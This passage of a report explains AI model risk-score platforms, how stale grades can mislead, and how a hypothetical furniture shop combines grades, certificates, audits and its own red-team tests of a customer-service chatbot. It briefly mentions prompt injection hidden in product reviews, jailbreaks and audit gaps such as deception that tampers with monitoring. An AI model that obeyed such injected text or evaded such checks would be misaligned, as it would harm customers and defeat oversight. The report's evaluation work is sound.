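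The university lab has less to sell, but it still has commercial ties. Microsoft researchers helped write its tests, and Microsoft sells access to AI models, including those of its partner OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT-4 nevertheless proved more vulnerable in the tests than the older GPT-3.5, which is some evidence that these ties didn't bias the results in OpenAI's favor.

LibrAI has a stronger reason to please developers, because the organisations on its leaderboard are also possible customers for safety testing. Its links to a university don't remove that incentive. Readers can check for favouritism more easily on AI Secure, where anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests on an open model without a key from the operator. Being able to repeat a test is more useful than knowing whether a university or a company ran it, because readers don't have to guess at anyone's motives.

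### Whether anyone is still testing

Even an honest operator can run out of money or interest, and its old grades may stay online. It is hard to tell how recent a RiskRubric grade is, because Sima gives a monthly schedule but the Cloud Security Alliance overview describes daily scoring. In the most detailed account, Gal Moyal told ReversingLabs that RiskRubric retests models monthly, scans new versions, and assesses a new model immediately when someone requests it.

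These accounts could be consistent if the software recalculates scores every day but repeats the full tests only once a month. In that case, a grade with today's date could rest mostly on tests from three weeks ago. CSA now marks the overview document as unavailable, so Moyal's schedule is the better guide to version 1. The operator could remove the confusion by printing the dates of the last full test and the last calculation on every report card.

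To scan every new version, the operator also has to notice when a model changes. For an open model, software can watch for a new commit hash. But the developer of a closed model can change it without changing its name, and the operator may not find out until the next monthly test.

Dates are the easiest way to spot a neglected platform. The table gives a dated result or update for the main platforms. Some may have newer results on their live pages, which are worth checking before relying on a score.

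| Platform | Dated result or update |
|---|---|
| AI Risk Database | August 2023, when it held over 260,000 models |
| AI Secure | 22 November 2024, the date shown on its page |
| Libra-Leaderboard | December 2024, its first release |
| Concordia AI's monitoring platform | Third quarter of 2025, the period of its first report |
| RiskRubric | September 2025, the summary of its first results |
| FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard | July 2026, when it ran its tests |
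| Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker | December 2026, its launch |

A live project page is weak evidence that a platform is being maintained. The AI Risk Database's project page still directed people to the database's website in January 2025, well over a year after the last dated count of models. When a platform shows no dates, the newest model on its list gives a rough idea of how old the list is. For example, Lakera's report on Llama 4 Scout can't be older than April 2025, when Meta released that model.

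An old grade for an open model can remain an accurate record of how the model performed, because the weights behind a commit hash don't change. But attackers learn new methods, so a model that resisted every known jailbreak in 2024 may fail against those of 2026. An operator that misses two scheduled rounds of tests should mark its grades as archived and remove the models from the current ranking.

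## Deciding how much a published score should count

Even a recent grade from an honest operator is only one piece of evidence about whether to buy a model. Suppose an online furniture shop wants a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries, looks up customers' orders and issues small refunds. One model it is considering, Birch, has a B. The shop has to work out what the B establishes and what else would have to be true for the chatbot to be safe.

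### From a grade to "safe for our use"

If the operator publishes good records, the shop can turn the B into claims like "This version of Birch, with no system prompt and at temperature 0, failed 10% of these 200 attacks on 12 October 2026, according to this judge." That is a sound starting point, but it describes a model answering test prompts, and the shop wants to know about a chatbot dealing with its customers. The shop needs several further claims to draw conclusions about the chatbot from the test result.

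| Further claim | Where to look for evidence | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The shop will use the version and settings that the operator tested | The submission record and the shop's own set-up | The hosting company runs a compressed copy |
| The tests cover the harms that matter to the shop | The list of indicators and some sample prompts | No test involves refunds |
| The results hold outside the test | Results on new prompts or other platforms | The developer trained the model on similar prompts |
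| The rest of the product adds no serious faults | A test of the finished chatbot | The order tool reveals other customers' addresses |
| The remaining failures are rare and mild enough to accept | The shop's estimates of attacks and their cost | One failure in ten is far too many |
| Nothing important has changed since the test | Dates and version names | The developer has replaced the model |

Engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries put such arguments in a safety case, which links each claim about a system's safety to evidence. Writing the claims down shows how much the conclusion depends on things the operator never examined. If the shop were 90% sure of each of the six further claims, and its doubts were independent, it would be only 53% sure that all six were true.

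Whether the remaining failures are acceptable depends on figures that only the shop has. Suppose 100 customers a month try to talk the chatbot into a refund they aren't owed. If 10% succeed and the average refund is $40, the shop loses $400 a month, which it might tolerate. If 100 people a month tried to get a stranger's address and 10% succeeded, the shop would expose ten customers' addresses a month, which it couldn't accept.

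### The gap between a model and a product

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports a growing recognition that safety is at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model. It gives the example of software that clinics use to turn recorded consultations into written notes. Researchers found that such software had added racial remarks, violent language and imaginary treatments to patients' records. The same mistakes would do much less harm in the captions of a holiday video.

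The furniture shop will add at least four things to the model, and each can make the chatbot safer or more dangerous.

The system prompt might limit the chatbot to discussing furniture, which would rule out many harmful conversations. It might also tell the chatbot to keep customers happy no matter what, which would make undeserved refunds easier to get.

Filters are separate programs that block harmful requests or replies. If a model fails 10% of the time and a filter catches 80% of the failures, the combined failure rate is 2%. This assumes the filter works equally well on every kind of failure, but a disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the filter. Filters also complicate comparisons between models. François and colleagues point out that most closed models come with some built-in protection when developers use them through an API, while people who run open models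 often have to add their own. A leaderboard may therefore compare a closed model with its filters to an open model without any.

The tools matter most for this chatbot. If the order tool has the same weakness as the salary tool in Snyk's HR-Pal test and returns any record the model requests, a customer who guesses an order number could get a stranger's address. If the tool first checks which customer has logged in, it won't return the address even when someone manipulates the model. For this harm, a model graded C is safer with that check in place than a model graded A without it.

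A shop's chatbot will give wrong answers if the shop supplies it with last year's returns policy, even if the underlying model has an excellent reliability score. An attacker could also hide instructions in a product review that the chatbot reads.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system by one part of it. RiskRubric's planned second version should reduce the problem by grading agents and MCP servers as well as models, but no public scanner will have tested this shop's chatbot with its own tools. The model still matters because the rest of the system has to compensate for a weak one, so François and colleagues strongly recommend that developers consult safety leaderboards when they choose a model.

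### How much a B should change a buyer's mind

A hypothetical example shows how much the shop could learn from a B. Suppose 20% of the models it might consider are unsuitable for its chatbot. Suppose also that 90% of the suitable models get a B or better, and so do 40% of the unsuitable ones. For 100 models, the numbers would be:

| | B or better | C or worse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 72 | 8 | 80 |
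| Unsuitable | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| All models | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Of the 80 models with a B or better, eight are unsuitable, so learning that a model has such a grade lowers the chance that it is unsuitable from 20% to 10%. A low grade is more informative, since 12 of the 20 models with a C or worse (60%) are unsuitable. But if the shop rejected all 20, it would lose eight suitable models.

The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, which is simplest to use with odds. The odds that a model is unsuitable are the chance that it is unsuitable divided by the chance that it is suitable, so 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. The rule is:

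odds after seeing a B = odds before × (share of unsuitable models with a B ÷ share of suitable models with a B)

Here "a B" includes anything better. The result is 0.25 × (0.4 ÷ 0.9), or 0.11, which corresponds to 10%.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If half of the candidates were unsuitable, a model with a B would have a 31% chance of being unsuitable. If only 20% were unsuitable, but 80% of those got a B, the grade would lower the chance only from 20% to 18%. Unsuitable models could easily get a B that often if the shop cared mainly about refund fraud and the platform didn't test for it.

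No platform appears to have published any of the three figures in this example. The share of unsuitable models depends on the use, but an operator could estimate all three figures for a common use such as customer service. The nearest published figure is that 54% of RiskRubric's models had an A or a B in September 2025, according to Hugging Face.

Knowing that 54% of models get an A or a B doesn't show how much a good grade lowers the risk that a model is unsuitable. If 20% of models are unsuitable and grades are unrelated to suitability, 54% of both suitable and unsuitable models would get a good grade, and the risk for a model with a good grade would still be 20%. The overall figure would also be 54% if about two-thirds of the suitable models and none of the unsuitable ones got a good grade, but the risk would then be zero. To find out how well its grades predict suitability, an operator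 would have to follow graded models into use and record what went wrong. No operator appears to have published such a comparison of its grades with later incidents.

### What company security ratings can predict

Companies that rate other firms' cybersecurity have had longer to make this comparison. They base their scores on evidence visible from outside a firm, such as its email settings and the services it exposes to the internet. Buyers and insurers use these scores (Hanad, Acheli and colleagues, 2026, *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings*).

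Bitsight, which uses a scale from 250 to 900, states that companies at or below 400 are five times more likely to suffer a publicly disclosed breach than those at or above 700. SecurityScorecard puts the risk of a breach for companies graded F at 13.8 times the risk for companies graded A. Both companies sell the ratings, and both figures compare the two ends of the scale, while a buyer more often has to choose between a B and a C.

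An academic study of hospitals found a weaker relationship. In *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches*, Choi and Johnson (2021) combined Bitsight's ratings with a US government register of health data breaches. They studied 257 hospitals that had reported a breach between 2014 and 2019, and 331 similar hospitals that hadn't.

Bitsight counts past breaches in its ratings, so a breach can lower a hospital's rating. A careless analyst might mistake that drop for a successful prediction, so Choi and Johnson used each hospital's rating from before the breach. They also compared each hospital with itself in different years, which removed the effect of lasting differences between hospitals, such as size.

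Each extra point on Bitsight's scale was associated with 0.6% lower odds of a breach. If that held over a wider range, an extra 100 points would be associated with about 45% lower odds. But the estimates for particular ratings were very uncertain.

| Bitsight rating | Estimated chance of a breach in a year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 49.4% | 21.5% to 77.2% |
| 350 | 43.9% | 11.7% to 76.0% |
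| 400 | 38.3% | 2.5% to 74.1% |
| 450 or higher | Below 32.9% | Includes zero |

Hospitals had an average rating of 630, so the study could establish a clear risk only for those far below average. It does little to help a buyer choose between suppliers rated 620 and 680.

The percentages also don't apply to hospitals in general. About 44% of the hospitals in the sample had reported a breach, compared with about 5% of the roughly 4,800 hospitals Choi and Johnson sampled from. The paper's abstract also gives a different range for hospitals with low ratings, 14% to 33%. The direction of the relationship is therefore more believable than the size of the risk.

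Hanad and colleagues cite a comparison in which several rating companies disagreed substantially about the same organisations. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022) warns that companies report breaches inconsistently and that outside ratings miss much of a company's internal security. A well-run company may notice and report more of its breaches, which would make good ratings look less useful than they are.

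An AI platform could copy the design of the hospital study but would struggle to find equally good records. US hospitals have to report large breaches of patient data, while many chatbot failures never become known outside the company. The operator would also need to adjust for how much people use each model. A popular model with an A could cause more incidents than an obscure one with a D just because it handles a thousand times as many conversations.

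The small number of graded models also makes it hard to check whether grades predict incidents. RiskRubric had graded about 150 models by September 2025, of which about 81 had an A or a B and 69 had a lower grade. Suppose 8 of the 81 and 14 of the 69 had a serious incident in the following year. The rates would be 10% and 20%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from a rate about 1 percentage point higher for the models with an A or a B to one 22 points lower. Even a twofold difference in risk could therefore be due to chance. The operator would have more data if it counted incidents for each product that uses a model, instead of for each model.

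### For and against using grades in purchasing

Supporters of shared grades argue that the usual alternative is no testing at all. Arnault Chazareix of the security company GitGuardian made this point about RiskRubric to ReversingLabs and called the platform a useful addition to performance leaderboards, which often rely on developers' own figures. Erich Kron of KnowBe4, another security company, said that testing several models can be difficult and expensive, so a trusted outsider's results are helpful. Security staff can also cite a shared grade when a colleague wants to use a fashionable model. According to Gal Moyal of Noma Security, companies in the Fortune 100 already use RiskRubric this way, though Noma built the scanner and benefits from such reports.

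Critics worry that grades go out of date. John Carberry of Xcape, who otherwise likes RiskRubric, told ReversingLabs that a score is "only valid for a moment in time" because developers keep changing their models. RiskRubric keeps its page current by scanning new versions, but that doesn't help a company that copies a B grade into a spreadsheet in March and uses it to approve a purchase in October.

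A grade can also give false confidence. The harm this does depends on what the buyer would have done without the grade. Suppose the furniture shop could test its finished chatbot, and the test would reject 70% of unsuitable models and 10% of suitable ones. With the earlier assumptions about grades, and if the test's mistakes are unrelated to the grade's, the results are:

| What the shop relies on | Chance that an approved model is unsuitable |
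|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| A grade of B or better | 10% |
| Its own test | 8% |
| Both | 4% |

Using the grade halves the risk for a shop that would otherwise have tested nothing, but a shop that cancels its own test after seeing a B raises its risk from 8% to 10%. Supporters and critics can therefore both be right about different buyers. The sensible policy is to use grades to choose which models to test, and never as a reason to skip the test.

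### Certificates

Unlike a grade, which describes a model's behaviour, a certificate usually covers a company's procedures. The Cloud Security Alliance, which leads RiskRubric, also runs a certification programme called STAR for AI. Its *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* presents the programme as a way for companies to document how their AI services meet security and governance expectations, with the results in a public registry.

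For Level 1 of the Cloud Security Alliance's (CSA's) STAR for AI, a company fills in a questionnaire about its own controls, based on a list called the AI Controls Matrix. It can also have CSA's software, Valid-AI-ted, score the answers. CSA launched Level 2 on 20 November 2025. According to CSA's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, a company needs a scored questionnaire and a certificate from an accredited body that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

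At Level 2, an outside body has checked how the company manages AI. The company still answers the questionnaire itself, and software scores the answers. CSA has since published *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026), with rules for outside bodies that assess companies against the matrix as part of an ISO assessment. A buyer should ask a supplier which of these checks it has passed.

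A certificate for a company's procedures can be useful alongside a model's grade, because a company with sound procedures is more likely to fix a fault when a customer reports one. But good procedures don't guarantee that a particular chatbot will keep addresses private. If a shop buys a finished chatbot, the supplier may have a certificate and the underlying model may have an A even though nobody has tested the chatbot itself.

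The two kinds of evidence would be more useful together. Reavis wrote in 2025 that CSA intended to link each RiskRubric indicator to a control in the matrix. If a supplier claimed to have a control against leaks of personal data but its model scored badly on the corresponding indicator, a buyer would know to ask about that control.

Some newer schemes test products directly. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the AICPA, a professional body for accountants, and the company AIUC. The offering combines SOC 2, a common examination of a service company's controls, with AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This is much closer to what the furniture shop needs. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, so she stands to benefit if buyers demand more of it.

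### Audits with inside access

Outside auditors can find things that a public platform can't, if a developer gives them access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit of a leading developer deserves.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | API access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Deliberate concealment; differences between the company's documents and its practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
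| AAL-2 | Months | Internal documents, samples of logs, interviews with staff | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine anything of concern | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Training data, weights and hardware; inspections at short notice | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

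A grade based on public information and ordinary API access doesn't meet even AAL-1, the lowest audit level. The platform's advantage is that it can cover many models. AAL-1 audits of 150 models would cost $45 million at $300,000 each, and few people would pay to audit a small model that books appointments. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, so they would probably gain from a larger market for audits, but the paper openly describes the limits of AAL-1. The auditor relies heavily on the company's own statements, and the conclusions don't stay valid for long.

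Outside evaluators' access in 2025 was at best close to AAL-1. The Future of Life Institute asked developers about outside testing before release. The longest continuous access an evaluator had was two to three weeks at OpenAI and three to five weeks at Google DeepMind. Both companies had let some evaluators test with the safety filters off, which a platform with an ordinary customer account can't do. But Google DeepMind's own experts rated how serious the findings were and wrote the reports. The institute's comparison lists no outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

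The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group of AI developers, argues that third-party assessments can complement internal safety processes but don't replace them. Developers have an interest in keeping control, but they also know more about their models than an outside tester can learn in three weeks. Outside assessments don't replace a buyer's own testing either, because even an AAL-4 audit of the developer wouldn't cover the furniture shop's order tool.

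### Promised audits and legal duties

More audits are planned in the United States. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 "to monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

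The December deadline applies only to hiring auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that there is no deadline for them to finish. Desai noted in November that the accord also doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai also warns that customers might mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. They could misread a letter grade in the same way.

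Public risk scores have no role in the reported commitments. An auditor could look at them, but a developer can't meet its obligation by citing a B grade on a leaderboard. Buyers also shouldn't expect useful findings on 1 January.

European rules put more weight on outside evaluation, but they don't give public scores a role either. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. They are exempt if a model is already proven to be about as safe as another, or if they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should get enough time and deep access, including to the model's internal signals and to versions with the fewest safety measures. An operator that only sends prompts to a public API doesn't have that access.

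The EU AI Act also requires a "conformity assessment" before a company puts an AI system on the market for certain high-risk uses. Fortune (2026) gave lending, social benefits and medical care as examples, and reported that some people read the Act and the code as implying a need for independent auditors. For many of the listed uses, including lending, the Act lets the provider do the assessment internally, although Fortune described it as external.

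A furniture shop's chatbot that answers questions about sofas would not normally count as high-risk. If the shop also used it to decide which customers could buy on credit, it probably would. A published score might then be a small part of the technical evidence, but it couldn't replace the assessment.

### A worked decision for a customer-service chatbot

The furniture shop can now decide how to use its grades. It is considering three models, Oak, Birch and Cedar, but can afford to build and test a chatbot with only one. All the figures in this example are invented.

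The shop most wants to avoid wrong delivery information, undeserved refunds and leaked addresses, so before looking at any scores, it first sets a minimum of 75 for each of the reliability, security and privacy pillars. Oak has the best composite score, 84, but scores only 62 for security, so the shop drops it. Cedar passes on reliability and security but scores 70 for privacy. Chance could explain a shortfall of five points, so the shop keeps Cedar in reserve. Birch has a composite score of 80 and passes on all three pillars.

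Birch's score for transparency is only 60. Reavis suggests extra monitoring for models with low transparency and stricter checks on what users type for models vulnerable to prompt injection. The shop decides to have its staff read 200 randomly chosen conversations a week for the first three months.

The operator tested a dated version of Birch through the developer's official API, so the shop next sets its chatbot to use the same version from the same API. A reseller offers Birch for half the price but won't state the precision of its copy, so the shop declines.

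The shop then builds the chatbot and tests all of it, including the system prompt, filter and tools, on a copy of its order system filled with invented customers. It sets the limits before the test starts.

| What the testers look for | Attempts | Most failures allowed | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals another customer's address | 300 | 0 | 6 |
| Gives a refund that the customer isn't owed | 300 | 3 | 2 |
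| Obeys instructions hidden in a product review | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives a wrong answer about deliveries or returns | 200 | 4 | 3 |
| Refuses a reasonable question | 200 | 6 | 4 |

The chatbot fails the address test. All six leaks happened when a tester gave someone else's real order number, because the order tool never checked who was asking. Switching to a model graded A might have made such leaks rarer, but the shop can remove the cause by making the tool return only the logged-in customer's orders. A programmer checks the new code, and the testers make 300 new attempts without getting an address. If the attempts are independent, this result alone rules out a failure rate above about 1%, and the tool's new identity check is even stronger evidence.

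The refund failures are within the limit. The 95% interval for 2 failures in 300 extends to 2.4%. At 100 attempts a month and $40 a refund, even that rate would cost the shop only $96 a month. The shop programs the refund tool to reject anything over $40, so a new trick can't cause a single large loss, and staff handle larger claims.

Finally, the shop decides when to test again. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that findings lapse when their main assumptions no longer hold. Following this advice, the shop will let its findings stand for at most three months, in line with the quarterly tests in AIUC-1. It will test sooner if the developer withdraws the version, anyone changes the system prompt or a tool, a new grade puts Birch below 75 on one of the three pillars, or a customer reports a serious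 failure.

The grades saved the shop from building three chatbots to find one worth testing, but they could not have revealed the fault in the order tool. The approval that the manager signs doesn't mention the B:

"The chatbot may use Birch, version of 2 October 2026, with order tool 1.1, to answer customers and refund up to $40. In 300 attempts on 24 November, testers could not obtain another customer's address. This approval ends on 24 February 2027, or earlier if the model, system prompt or tools change."
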